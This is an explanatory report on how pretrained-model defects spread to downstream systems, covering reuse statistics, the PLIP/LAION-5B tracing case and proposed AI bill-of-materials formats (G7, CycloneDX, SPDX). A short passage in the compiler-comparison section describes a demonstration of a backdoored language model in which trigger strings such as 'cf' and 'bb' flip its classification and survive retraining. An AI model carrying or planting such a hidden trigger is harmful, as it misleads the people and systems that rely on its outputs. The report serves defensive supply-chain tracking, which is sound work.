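# Defects inherited from pretrained models, and proposals to record model versions and known failures

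## How models are built on other models, and the comparison with a faulty compiler

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence take a model that somebody else has trained and adapt it, copy it or send requests to it over a network. The original model is a *base model*, and anything built on it is a *downstream system*. Reusing a model saves a lot of money and computing time compared with training one from scratch. However, a defect in a base model (a property that makes it behave wrongly on some inputs) can pass into downstream systems whose developers did not cause it and may never hear of it.

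Software engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, and several proposals are based on their remedy, a shared, machine-readable record of exactly which model each system uses and how that model fails. Some people would rather put the effort into securing model files or testing each finished system. Choosing between these approaches requires knowing how models are built from one another and how closely a faulty model resembles a faulty compiler, the natural comparison in software.

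### Ways of building on a base model

A model consists mostly of its *weights*, or parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step until the outputs come close to what the trainers want. The publisher of an *open-weight model* lets anyone download the weights and run the model. The supplier of a *hosted model* keeps the weights, and customers send in text and get text back. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers who were adding AI features used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both (reported by the Japanese site @IT in *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差*, 2026).

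Fine-tuning is the simplest way to build on an open-weight model. A developer takes the base model's weights and continues training on a smaller dataset, such as 20,000 customer-service conversations, and any of the weights can change slightly. The result is a complete model, saved in its own file. When the extra data is large and general, such as all the Turkish text the developer can find, people call this continued pretraining, but the mechanism is the same.

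An *adapter* leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. In low-rank adaptation, a common form, the developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two smaller matrices, B and A. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, for example, B could be 4,096 by 8 and A 8 by 4,096. W then holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many, so adapters take few resources to train and are easy to share. An adapter works only with its base model, so anyone who uses the adapter also runs the entire base model.

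Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantization is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes any defects, although rounding can add new ones. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging two fine-tunes of the same ancestor, so the resulting model has more than one parent.

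In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to reproduce its answers. The student can have a different design and need not share any weights with the teacher, so comparing the two files may show no relation. Public records also do little to reveal the link. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees from the metadata on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models. Their trees have branches for fine-tunes, adapters, quantizations and merges, but not for distillation.

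A customer using a hosted model builds instructions, a search function and some output checks around it. Laufer and colleagues point out that the weights, code and training data of fully closed models stay hidden. Because the customer holds no copy, the supplier can change the model without changing its name. Many products also combine several models. In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 401 open-source projects that relied on pretrained models for a core function and found that 52.6% used more than one such model.

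### How concentrated reuse is

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026. The August 2025 study by Laufer and colleagues covered 1.86 million. Many of these models are derived from another model on the platform. IBM's Granite 3.1, a modest example, had 18 direct derivatives, of which five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantizations. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own, but the whole tree contained 146 derivatives over five generations, many of them from contributors outside IBM.

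*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models it examined derive from a small number of others. It started with 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, 2,008 of which listed the models they used, which gave 2,975 models. The paper calls any model that an application links to directly a "base model", even if it was fine-tuned from another model, as 42.8% of these were. An automated crawler followed the fine-tuning links from each base model up to its ancestors and down to its descendants, which brought the total to 109,211 models. Of these, 98,436 (90.1%) traced back to 161 base models. The longest chain, in the family of Cohere's Command R, was 40 steps deep.

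The 90% figure needs care because the crawler gathered every descendant of any model it reached, so large families were bound to fill the collection. The links between models also depend on what uploaders chose to declare. Models appear to be reused much less among the applications. The most popular model, the image generator FLUX.1-dev, directly served 64 applications, and 2,059 of the 2,975 models served only one. The count of 98,436 derivatives also doesn't show how many products are in use. In a spring review of its own platform, Hugging Face (2026) reported that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each. The same review provides better evidence that actual use is concentrated, since the 200 most popular models, roughly 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

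The chain of 40 is unusual, since most chains in the collection had between zero and two steps. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that models two or more rounds removed from their origin accounted for 7% of downloads. A defect in a popular base model would therefore spread mainly to the many models within one or two steps of it, rather than down a long chain.

Alibaba's Qwen is the most heavily reused model family, but counts of its derivatives vary widely. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026, or more than 200,000 if every model whose tags mention Qwen is included. Alibaba claimed over 300,000 in August, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Hugging Face's autumn review put the figure at more than 170,000, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网 (2026) in *Hugging Face最新报告*. The counts differ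 partly because the number of derivatives grew and partly because the definitions of a derivative differ. Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly* dataset lists 94,320 of 134,553 Qwen derivatives (70%) as adapters, which keep the original weights unaltered.

### The faulty compiler

A compiler translates source code into the binary instructions that a processor runs, and it can have bugs like any other program. Suppose a compiler mistranslates subtraction inside a certain kind of loop. A payroll program with such a loop then computes wrong totals even though its source code is correct, and the same bug affects every other program with such a loop that goes through that compiler. The payroll programmer won't find the mistake by rereading the program's source, but someone can still find it in the compiler's source.

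A planted fault can be much harder to find. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984), the co-creator of Unix, described a C compiler that he had altered to add a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. The login program's source showed no sign of the backdoor, but anyone who read the compiler's source could see the alteration. Thompson therefore made a second alteration so that the compiler inserted both whenever it compiled a new version of itself, as *Ken Thompson's "cc hack"*, a short summary of the lecture, explains. He could then delete both from the compiler's source, and each new version built with the altered compiler would still contain them.

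Thompson called a compiler's miscompilation of a certain pattern a "bug" if it was accidental and a "Trojan horse" if it was deliberate, in a passage quoted in LeFebvre's mailing-list post *Trojan horses* (1985). He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects anyone from untrusted code, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015).

An accidental defect in a base model corresponds to an ordinary bug in a compiler. A *backdoor* is a planted defect that shows only when a particular trigger appears in the input, and it corresponds to a Trojan horse in a compiler.

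### How far the comparison carries

The comparison with a faulty compiler works well for shared exposure, where one defect can affect many systems. Lohn (2021) described this danger early on in *Poison in the Well*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The brief begins with Heartbleed, an accidental flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A handful of volunteers maintained the library, yet at least 44 of the 100 leading websites were vulnerable when the flaw became public in April 2014. Lohn argued that pretrained models put developers in the same position, since contamination in one model may reach every system that depends on it. The incidents in the brief all concern ordinary software, and its evidence on models comes from laboratory demonstrations, but its description of who would be exposed fits the later figures on reuse.

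Downstream developers, like users of a faulty compiler, also cannot see the fault, and their position is if anything worse. The user of an open-source compiler can read its source. A model's weights are uncommented numbers, and the closest equivalent to source, the training data and the code that prepared it, is rarely released with them. Of sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Even a published dataset is weak evidence of what a model was trained on because, as Lohn noted, a publisher could release a clean dataset beside a model trained on a malicious one, which is nearly the same trick as Thompson's. In one demonstration that Lohn describes, attackers made unusual letter combinations such as "cf" and "bb" decide whether a language model classed a review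 as positive or negative. The model otherwise behaved normally, and a user could retrain it on new data without removing the trigger. How often defects survive further training has to be determined by experiment. The comparison may be too pessimistic on this point, because a compiler puts the same error into every matching program, while fine-tuning changes the weights and may remove a defect.

An annotated edition of Thompson's lecture points to a countermeasure to his attack in a later doctoral dissertation. In outline, the method is to compile the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler and check whether the results agree. This requires the full source and a process that gives the same output each time, and the training of large models seldom provides either.

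The comparison with a faulty compiler is weakest when someone has found the fault and wants to fix it. A programming language has a specification that defines what each construct must do, so a compiler that gets subtraction wrong breaks an identifiable rule. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists unit tests, code reviews and specification checks for open-source software, and performance evaluation, bias assessment and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) for language models. No document defines a model's correct reply to every request. Arithmetic hardly needs one, but two competent readers may disagree about whether a summary of a legal judgment is defective at all.

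A model's faults are also harder to reproduce than a compiler's. A compiler normally gets the same program wrong every time, so an engineer can send its maintainers ten lines of code that show the problem. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, and they fail on some share of inputs. Ma and colleagues describe a user who told a compressed version of Llama 3.1 to say "this is a test". Sometimes it did, and sometimes it returned nothing, while a smaller Llama 3.2 model replied properly each time. It isn't clear that the weights were to blame, since the software that serves a model can also lose a reply. Switching the randomness off is only a partial fix, because a slight rewording of the request can still change the result. Reports therefore have to give failure rates. If a defect shows in one request out of 200, a developer who tries 100 independent requests has a 61%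 chance (0.995 to the power of 100) of seeing no failure.

Once the maintainers have patched a compiler, developers can correct their programs by recompiling the unchanged source, which mostly takes machine time. After the maintainers fix a base model, the work needed to correct a model built on it depends on how the developer used the base model.

| Way of reuse | What the downstream developer must do after a fix to the base model |
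|---|---|
| Quantization | Compress the corrected weights again and test |
| Merging | Merge again from corrected parents and test |
| Adapter | Try the old adapter on the new weights, and probably retrain it |
| Fine-tuning | Find the original data, repeat the training and test |
| Distillation | Collect new answers from the corrected teacher and train the student again |
| Calling a hosted model | Install nothing, but test instructions and checks against the changed model |

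Quantization is the step most like recompiling. In the Granite tree, the 13 quantizations directly under IBM's model would be easy to redo. The five fine-tunes would each need their original data and a new training run. All the models descended from two of those fine-tunes would have to wait for the developers in between, some of whom may no longer maintain their models. Yasmin and colleagues also warn that updates or retraining can alter behaviour unpredictably, so a developer who adopts a corrected base model has to retest things that used to work.

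### How ordinary software keeps track of known faults

The proposals for models imitate a software remedy that depends largely on careful naming. Each release of a library has a version number, and by convention the publisher does not change that version's code after release. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components and their versions, including components needed only by other components. A Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier is a public label for a single flaw. For example, CVE-2024-3660 is a flaw in Keras, part of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, that allowed attackers to inject their own code. For each identifier, public databases list the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw, if there is one.

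In 2019, researchers found a flaw in NumPy, a numerical library for Python. Lohn reports that it was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity because it let attackers run any code they liked. A company whose product uses TensorFlow may never have chosen NumPy, but TensorFlow depends on it. If the company keeps an SBOM, a short program can flag the product if the listed version of NumPy is affected. The developers then install a fixed version, run their tests and ship an update.

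Ma and colleagues did this matching for the 8,862 libraries they traced behind their applications and found 1,229 CVE records that applied, 1,152 of them with a fix available. Even so, 49% of the applications depended on at least one library with a known vulnerability, and for 70% of those a fixed version was already out. Many developers still don't make the repairs that a register makes possible.

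As early as 2021, Lohn wanted a similar inventory for machine learning that included data and models, and a list of the most critical components with their *hashes*, short strings computed from a file that change if any part of the file changes. AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) now extend the SBOM to cover data and models. However, only 21.2% of the projects studied by Yasmin and colleagues documented their models anywhere outside the code, and a typical line of code in the study loads "bert-base-multilingual-cased" by name, with no version. Ma and colleagues found no standard public database of model faults to match against. They searched user discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub for words such as "toxicity" and "hallucination" and found 3,919 candidate reports about models, of which 325 remained after a manual check.

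## The case for a shared record of model versions and known failures

Developers can already check their software libraries against public lists of known flaws, and supporters of a shared record want the same for models. A *model record* is a structured, machine-readable description of one model. It identifies the model's exact version, lists the models and datasets used to build it (its *lineage*), and describes its known failures. If someone discovered a fault in a base model, the owner of any system built on that model could look up the fault instead of having to rediscover it.

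### Why a lookup would help

Because 200 models account for about half of the downloads on Hugging Face, a fault in one of them can reach many systems. Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, warn that inherited flaws sometimes surface months or even years after a model's release. By then other developers have built on the model, and its publisher has no good way to reach them, because publishers of open weights seldom know who downloaded their model, let alone who downloaded someone else's fine-tune of it.

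Suppose 300 companies have built products on the same base model, and in one request out of 2,000 the model misreads a decimal comma and turns "2,5 mg" into 25 mg. Each company tries 500 requests before launch. The chance that a company sees no failure is 0.9995 to the power of 500, or 78%, so about 234 companies would launch without knowing about the fault. The other 66 would each find it separately. Once one company has described the fault in a shared record, the other 299 can test their own products on a few dozen doses written with decimal commas.

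These figures are invented, and the example assumes that all 300 products inherit the fault unchanged, which fine-tuning might prevent. Still, a developer who knows what to look for needs far fewer tests than one who searches at random. Sharing helps most with rare faults because a single team is least likely to find them.

Base models need this exchange of information more than most components do, because the people who can correct a base model cannot know what others will use it for, and those who do know cannot correct it. A committee of researchers and company engineers at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology explained this in *機械学習品質マネジメントにおける AI の新潮流への対応* (2023), a paper on generative AI. With a shared record, a hospital supplier that noticed the misread doses could report them to the base model's developer and other users.

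Friedman and Leiserson (2026) make a broader case for AI bills of materials in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Their operational argument is that when news of a vulnerability arrives, an organisation with a good inventory can quickly work out whether it has the component, how the problem affects it and what to do. An inventory can also help answer questions that nobody foresaw. They note that one of the most insidious recent attacks on the software supply chain came from a single contributor who is still anonymous, and a company that hears such news needs to know which of its components that person worked on.

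The economic reason is that buyers currently find it hard to tell a carefully sourced model from a badly sourced one, so suppliers gain little by taking care. Better information would reward those who do. The strategic reason is that models and datasets are now part of critical systems and deserve the same supply-chain scrutiny as other parts. Congress has passed a requirement that US government contractors certify that they use no hardware components from three named Chinese companies. A contractor that could not say where its models came from would struggle to comply with a similar rule for AI.

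The operational reason seems the strongest of these, because an organisation can benefit from its own inventory even if its suppliers and customers do nothing. The economic reason depends on suppliers filling in the records honestly and buyers reading them. Friedman and Leiserson accept that a bill of materials lists what went into a system and cannot fully capture how that system behaves at a given moment. Their proposed entries for models include lineage but no separate entry for known failures, so an organisation could look up whether it is affected only if there were also a list of failures to match against, as CVE provides for software.

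### Earlier forms of documentation

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a short document in which a publisher describes a model's intended uses, performance and ethical issues. Around the same time, IBM researchers proposed FactSheets, in which the supplier of an AI service declares similar facts about it, much as a manufacturer declares that an appliance meets a safety standard. Each document describes one supplier's product, but neither gives a program a reliable way to find all the other products that share an ancestor with it.

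Wang and colleagues point out that model cards on Hugging Face are free-text files. A person can partly understand a card that says a model is "fine-tuned from a recent Llama checkpoint", but a program cannot tell which of the many Llama models the publisher used. Later projects solved part of this problem. Croissant is a machine-readable format for datasets, but not for models, and Ecosystem Graphs, from 2023, links models to the assets they depend on.

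Security agencies have proposed a similar idea, adapted from software. In 2023 the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote that software bills of materials should cover AI models and the data behind them, as Friedman and Leiserson recount. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies followed with a vision statement in 2025 and guidelines in 2026.

Advice on quality developed more slowly than advice on security. AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), the third edition in English, encourages developers to track the versions of the software in their systems and the bugs in that software. It suggests tools that use Common Platform Enumeration, a shared scheme for naming components, and notes that the CVE list omits bugs that don't directly affect security.

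Ordinary bugs matter here because training can hide them. If a library in the training loop is faulty, the model may adapt to the fault, so training appears to succeed while quality suffers. Fixing the library can then make the model perform worse, and the developer may have to choose between retraining the model and keeping the old version of the library. AIST does not recommend either option in general, but wants developers to record the reasons for their choice.

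All of this concerns software libraries. The fourth edition, AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (December 2023, in Japanese), repeats it and adds a short discussion of building on large general-purpose models. A developer who does this has no contract with the model's maker and cannot assign the maker any of the quality work. The developer therefore has to study whatever quality information the maker supplies and make up the shortfall alone. Each maker also reports quality in its own measures.

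AIST doubts that developers who reuse a trained model can manage its quality adequately by testing samples of its output without analysing its training data. AIST's guideline urges them to get as much detail about the original data as they can, and to combine analysis of that data with output testing.

In the generative AI annex to the fourth edition, AIST recommends choosing base models whose makers disclose enough for others to manage quality. It also lists, as future work, finding an efficient way for companies in a supply chain to exchange quality information when they do not work closely together. A shared register of model failures would largely serve this purpose, though AIST did not propose one.

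### LAION-5B and the PLIP search

LAION-5B is a public dataset of about five billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in the dataset. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled it, took it offline that month. Models already trained on it, including early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, stayed in use.

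Withdrawing a dataset stops new downloads but doesn't change the weights of models already trained on it. No one had a complete list of the affected models, either. Similar cases preceded LAION-5B. Wang and colleagues name three image datasets with privacy or consent problems (DukeMTMC, Labeled Faces in the Wild and MS-Celeb-1M) and write that products derived from such datasets remain online even after some retractions. Labeled Faces in the Wild was still downloaded more than 3,000 times in one month of 2024.

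Wang and colleagues at the Mila institute, McGill University and Google wanted to know how hard it is to trace such a problem downstream. They searched popular medical imaging datasets for known ethical problems or possible contamination, which led them to PLIP, a widely used model that relates pathology images to text. PLIP's developers had trained it on Twitter data and 32,000 images from LAION-5B. The researchers then searched papers, training documentation and model cards for other models that used PLIP.

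They found at least four. R2T-MIL analyses pathology images, and another model predicts tumour and immune characteristics of breast cancer from tissue images. VLM-CPL classifies pathology images without labels from human experts, and PathLDM generates pathology images from text descriptions. Each took at least two hours to review, and the whole process took more than 60 hours.

Four reviews at two hours each take only eight hours, so most of the time was presumably spent finding PLIP and reading papers to see which models used it. A lineage record would remove most of that work. Without one, anyone else with the same question would have had to repeat the search, and could not have been sure of finding every model descended from PLIP.

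The PLIP case is much weaker as evidence of harm. Wang and colleagues suspected that PLIP's training data contained illegal images, because its developers had not filtered rigorously for them, but they did not find any. Even if LAION-5B had contained 1,000 such images, a random sample of 32,000 from its five billion images would have had only about a 0.6% chance of including one. LAION-5B may have contained more illegal images than are known, but PLIP's developers were looking for pathology images, which makes it even less likely that they included an illegal one.

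Wang and colleagues also asked whether models derived from PLIP must comply with data-use policies that Twitter, now X, adopted after the developers collected their data. They say lawyers and regulators still contest the question.

Neither concern is a defect that makes a model behave wrongly, and the researchers did not measure any misbehaviour in the four downstream models. The case is good evidence that tracing is slow, the part of the argument that most needs evidence. It does not show whether a faulty base model would have made these four models worse.

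### Unified model records

Wang and colleagues propose a *unified model record*, which they keep in a public repository. Each record is a JSON or YAML text file that both people and programs can read. It lists the model's parents in a fixed form so that a program can trace them, and it should contain evaluation results in both numbers and words. When a developer makes a new model from an existing one, the new record can reuse most of the old one's entries, which saves typing and avoids copying errors.

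Records need version numbers because models and their dependencies change. For example, LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset in 2024, and a warning about the original should not apply to a model trained only on the cleaned one. If a record lists only "LAION", readers can't tell which version the model was trained on.

Wang and colleagues cite PyPI and npm, the public collections of Python and JavaScript packages, as examples of how to maintain the records. Volunteers there keep package descriptions accurate, even for packages they didn't write. Such volunteers would be important for models because many publishers lose interest in a model after releasing it. A central index would keep the records consistent, and software would turn each one into a web page, a PDF or a diagram of the model's ancestry.

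Companies could also keep records of their own products in a private repository and combine them with the public ones. This addresses the worry that a shared record would force companies to reveal what is in their products, because a company can download the public warnings and check them against its private records on its own computers.

When the paper appeared in October 2024, more than 50 records were available, a tiny number compared with the roughly 3.2 million models now on Hugging Face. One record covered LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 13B, a model that answers questions about images. Wang and colleagues call the system a proof of concept. It shows that people can write such records and that software can display them, but automatic warnings were still only planned, and the researchers had not yet tested whether a warning would reach the right owners.

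### How a warning would travel

Wang and colleagues compare their planned warnings to npm's audit command, which checks a project's dependencies for known vulnerabilities. They do not detail the procedure, but a natural version has four steps.

1. Someone reports a fault. A maintainer adds it to the record of the exact model or dataset version, together with a test that reveals it.
2. A program finds every record that names the flagged version as a parent, then every record that names one of those models as a parent, and continues until it finds no more. It visits each record once, so a merged model with two exposed parents gets a single warning.
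3. The program marks every model it has reached "exposed, not yet tested".
4. The program notifies the owners. They run the test and change the mark to "affected" or "fault not found", and they state how many tests they ran.

The mark in step 3 is deliberately cautious. A model descended from a faulty one could have the fault, but further training may have removed it. A clean result is weak evidence if the owner ran only a few tests, so even after a model passes, its descendants should keep their own marks until somebody tests them.

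In the PLIP case, the procedure would have begun in December 2023 with a flag on LAION-5B. The program would have found PLIP one link away and PathLDM one link further on, marked both as exposed, and notified their owners. The other three medical models appeared only between February and April 2024, so to catch them the program would have had to check each new record as it arrived and mark any model whose record named PLIP as a parent.

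The most useful next step would have been to check PLIP's training images. Child-protection organisations hold digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and PLIP's developers could have asked for a comparison with the 32,000 images in their training set. If nothing matched, they would have entered the result in PLIP's record. PathLDM's owners could then have closed their warning, and the owners of the three later models could have closed theirs as soon as it arrived, provided that none of the four models used LAION-5B in some other way. One check would have answered the question for five models, which is perhaps the best illustration of what a shared record could do.

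Wang and colleagues cite research indicating that models like PLIP can retain training images, and that an attacker might reconstruct them, even though such models do not generate images. After a match, each owner would still have had to find out whether their own model had retained any. A warning about Twitter's terms would have reached the four models through the same links, but no technical test could settle the question it raised, and the owners would have needed legal advice.

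PLIP has few known descendants, but a warning about a popular Qwen model could produce thousands of notices, many of them about models that hardly anyone uses. The program could rank the notices if the records included how each model was made from its parent. Adapters and quantizations would rank near the top because they stay closest to the base model. Fine-tunes would follow, with the most downloaded first.

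A computer can follow the links in moments, but somebody has to write them down first. Judging by the PLIP search, doing this after release would take roughly two hours per model. At that rate, the 200 most downloaded models on Hugging Face would take 400 hours, which a small team could manage in a few weeks, but all 3.2 million models would take more than six million hours. A record that covered most models would therefore depend on publishers entering a model's parents at release, when they already know them.

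Some publishers know which models theirs were built from but will not disclose them. Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest commercial suppliers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so this information will often be missing for the most widely used models. They want records to list such gaps as "known unknowns". If a warning were issued about LAION-5B, for example, customers of an image model with undisclosed training data would see the mark "lineage unknown" and have reason to ask the supplier whether the model used the dataset. Without the mark, the model would look the same as one that had never used it.

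## What the proposed formats record

Cybersecurity agencies have mostly worked on what a model record should contain, and their lists of recommended entries leave the choice of file format to the supplier. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two machine-readable formats in wide use for software bills of materials, have added entries for models.

### The G7's seven clusters

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's concept paper *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) outlined what a bill of materials for AI should contain. Experts from the member countries' agencies, led by Germany and Italy, then worked out the details, and the group published *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements* on 12 May 2026. The group calls each entry an element and sorts the elements into seven clusters.

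| Cluster | Elements | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself, including its author, date and signature |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, its components and the data that flows between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, training and limits |
| Dataset properties | 10 | The data used to train and test the models |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware on which the system runs |
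| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certificates and a link to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Measures such as robustness to attack and uptime |

These add up to 50 elements. Friedman and Leiserson give the total as 48, which appears to be a miscount.

The dataset elements would have been useful in the LAION case. They include an identifier, a hash and an entry for any older dataset that the new one largely reuses, so a record could distinguish LAION's original release from the cleaned one. The group also considered an element for how much an AI system decides by itself, which would help people judge the damage a compromised system could do. It left this out because countries may deal with autonomy in different ways, for instance through safety rules.

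### The 13 model elements

Several of the model elements identify the model. The *name* is for people, and a model can have more than one. Programs can use the *identifier* to look the model up in a database. The *version* distinguishes one release from another, and should be "unknown" if the producer doesn't give one. The *producer* can be more than one company, such as one that trained the base model and one that fine-tuned it. The *timestamp* is the date of the latest update.

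The *hash value* and *hash algorithm* let users check that they have the file the record describes. The G7 definition uses the term "executable component artifact", which suits an ordinary program better than a model. For models, the group suggests hashing the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts", which leaves the choice of file open. Alibaba's Qwen-7B, for example, comes as eight files of weights and several smaller files, so two people who hash different files will record different values for the same model. A customer of a hosted model has no file to hash and can only enter "unknown".

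The *licence* states the terms of use. The model's *properties* include its size and architecture, and its *input-output properties* include the kinds of data it handles and how much text it can process at once. The *training properties* and *external references* are mostly links to documents such as model cards and research papers.

The last element, the *description*, has to hold nearly everything else a downstream developer would want to know, including the model's capabilities, its "known weaknesses and limitations", the model it was fine-tuned or distilled from, any known derivatives, and the software libraries it needs. A supplier can write all of this as ordinary prose. If one supplier writes "may misread decimal commas" and another writes "number formatting issues in European documents", a program can't reliably tell that both describe the same fault.

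Suppliers can also record lineage in the metadata cluster, using the *dependency relationship* element to state that one component largely derives from another. The group had copied and modified software in mind, but a fine-tuned model fits the definition well enough. Using this element is more useful than mentioning the base model only in the description, because it gives programs a link to follow.

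Failures can also be recorded in the security cluster, under *vulnerability referencing*. This field links to a database of known vulnerabilities in the model or system, so that users can decide whether to deploy it where those vulnerabilities matter. The suggested example is a fixed link to the supplier's own security pages. A supplier can update such a page as people find new faults, whereas a description written at release soon goes out of date. But the record then contains only an address, so a program can't extract any information about the faults from the record alone. The supplier's page may also be the only one to link to, since Ma and colleagues found no standard public database of model faults.

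The working group states that a bill of materials for AI is not enough by itself to improve security, and that users also need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, expects the group's list to change as the technology develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

### The general list for software

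The elements that identify a model are already well established for ordinary software. The *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA issued with 17 partner organisations on 29 July 2026, has 17 data fields for software of every kind. Seven of the G7's 13 model elements have direct counterparts among these fields: name, identifier, version, producer, hash value, hash algorithm and licence. The model's description has no counterpart, so suppliers cannot borrow an established way of recording a model's failures.

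CISA and its partners apply their list to AI systems but add no fields for them. They say the contents of model cards and "data cards" may be useful and refer readers to the G7 document. They let an SBOM leave out files that are not code, which might allow a supplier to omit a model's weights, since weights are numbers. However, CISA does count AI systems among the components that software can contain.

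Model records would also improve under the rule that an author should state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. Friedman and Leiserson's "known unknowns" cover both, but a customer would want to know which applies, because a supplier who is withholding information can still answer questions about it.

### How CycloneDX describes a model

CycloneDX began in 2017 at OWASP, a software security foundation. Ecma's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines the current version, 1.7, as an international standard. A CycloneDX file is a JSON file with separate sections, including ones for components, services and vulnerabilities. A model is a component of the type "machine-learning-model".

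OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, demonstrates the format with Qwen-7B. It identifies the model by a Package URL, a standard form of address for software components:

`pkg:huggingface/Qwen/Qwen-7B@ef3c5c9c57b252f3149c1408daf4d649ec8b6c85`

The address gives the platform, the publisher and the model's name. The string after the @ sign is a *commit hash*, which Hugging Face's version-control system computes for one saved state of the model's files. If the publisher replaces a file, the hash changes. Models often lack the version numbers that software packages have, so the guide also enters the commit hash as the version. If several quantizations are stored in the same place, a supplier can add a file name to the address to identify one of them.

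CycloneDX records lineage in an entry called *pedigree*, which lists a model's ancestors. Each ancestor is a component with an identifier and may have its own bill of materials, so a program can trace a product back to its base model and earlier models. A publisher can list known descendants in the same way.

A careless supplier can still leave out the version, as happens in the guide's own example. The example lists Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the ancestor of a Llama model from the company Unsloth, but gives no commit hash. If someone reported a fault in one version of Meta's files, readers could not tell from this record whether Unsloth had started from that version.

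Limitations go into a list called *technicalLimitations* as free text. One of the guide's sample entries warns that the model can fall into repetitive loops if the software always picks the most likely next word. An engineer could act on that warning, but a program could not, because the entry has no fixed fields for the inputs that cause the fault, how often it occurs or a test that reveals it.

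The part of Ecma's standard for vulnerabilities has much more structure. An author can record a vulnerability's source, its severity, a recommended response and the affected versions of each component. Vulnerabilities can be published in a separate file and revised without changing the affected products' bills of materials. A product's supplier can also state whether a vulnerability in a component can be exploited in that product, so customers do not have to investigate faults that cannot affect them.

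This is fairly close to the warnings that Wang and colleagues planned, because it links a fault to a version. However, the format was designed for security flaws, and it does not easily fit a case where a model misreads a dose with no attacker involved. Suppliers would also need to agree on how to describe such failures.

An author can list a hosted model in the part for services, recording the address the product calls, how the product authenticates and what data it sends. This shows that the product relies on the service, but not necessarily which weights the supplier is running on a given day.

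CycloneDX lets authors mark a list of parts as complete, incomplete or unknown, and cite the person or tool that supplied each piece of information. But the standard doesn't define a way to enforce accuracy or completeness. One example in the guide gives Qwen-7B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as 58.2, with a confidence interval of 94.28 to 95.72. The score is far outside the interval, apparently because the writer applied a margin of 0.72 to the confidence level, 95%, instead of to the score. The same margin around the score would give 57.48 to 58.92. A program that only checked whether the right entries were present would accept the record.

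### How SPDX describes a model

SPDX is a Linux Foundation project. The scope of version 3.0.1 includes AI models, datasets, security vulnerabilities and other defects (SPDX, 2024). A draft of version 3.0 is going through the international standards process as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — SPDX® Specification V3.0* (2026).

Version 3.1 is still in development. In January, SPDX (2026) announced a first release candidate for testing and warned that some features might change or be removed. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) described a revised AI profile, new profiles for matters such as safety and services, and plans for a second candidate. Bennet co-chairs the group responsible for the AI and dataset profiles. SPDX's news posts from January to early September did not announce a final release.

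An SPDX file describes items and the relationships between them. A model is an *AIPackage*, a kind of software package, so it can have a version, an identifier and a hash. The relationships in SPDX 3.0.1 include *trainedOn* and *testedOn*, which connect a model to its datasets, and *hasAssociatedVulnerability*, which connects it to a vulnerability. SPDX's *Object Property*, a list from an older version, also has *ancestorOf* and *descendantOf*, which suit a base model and its fine-tunes. The 3.1 candidate raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76, according to Bennet.

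SPDX has a much looser format for limitations. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a summary of the fields, lists *limitation* as optional text with at most one entry per model, so a supplier who knows of several failures would have to describe them all in one passage. The definition of *limitation* in the SPDX 3.1 candidate describes it as free-form text that is "not guaranteed to be exhaustive", and gives poor accuracy for a certain demographic group as an example.

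A supplier can also leave the field empty and still comply. The rules specific to SPDX's AI profile in version 3.0.1 require only two things of every model: the licence that the supplier declares and the licence that the record's author concludes is correct. A record can satisfy both rules without listing any training data, ancestor or limitations. A hospital that asked its suppliers for "a conformant SPDX record" might therefore receive very little of what it wanted, and would do better to name the entries it needs.

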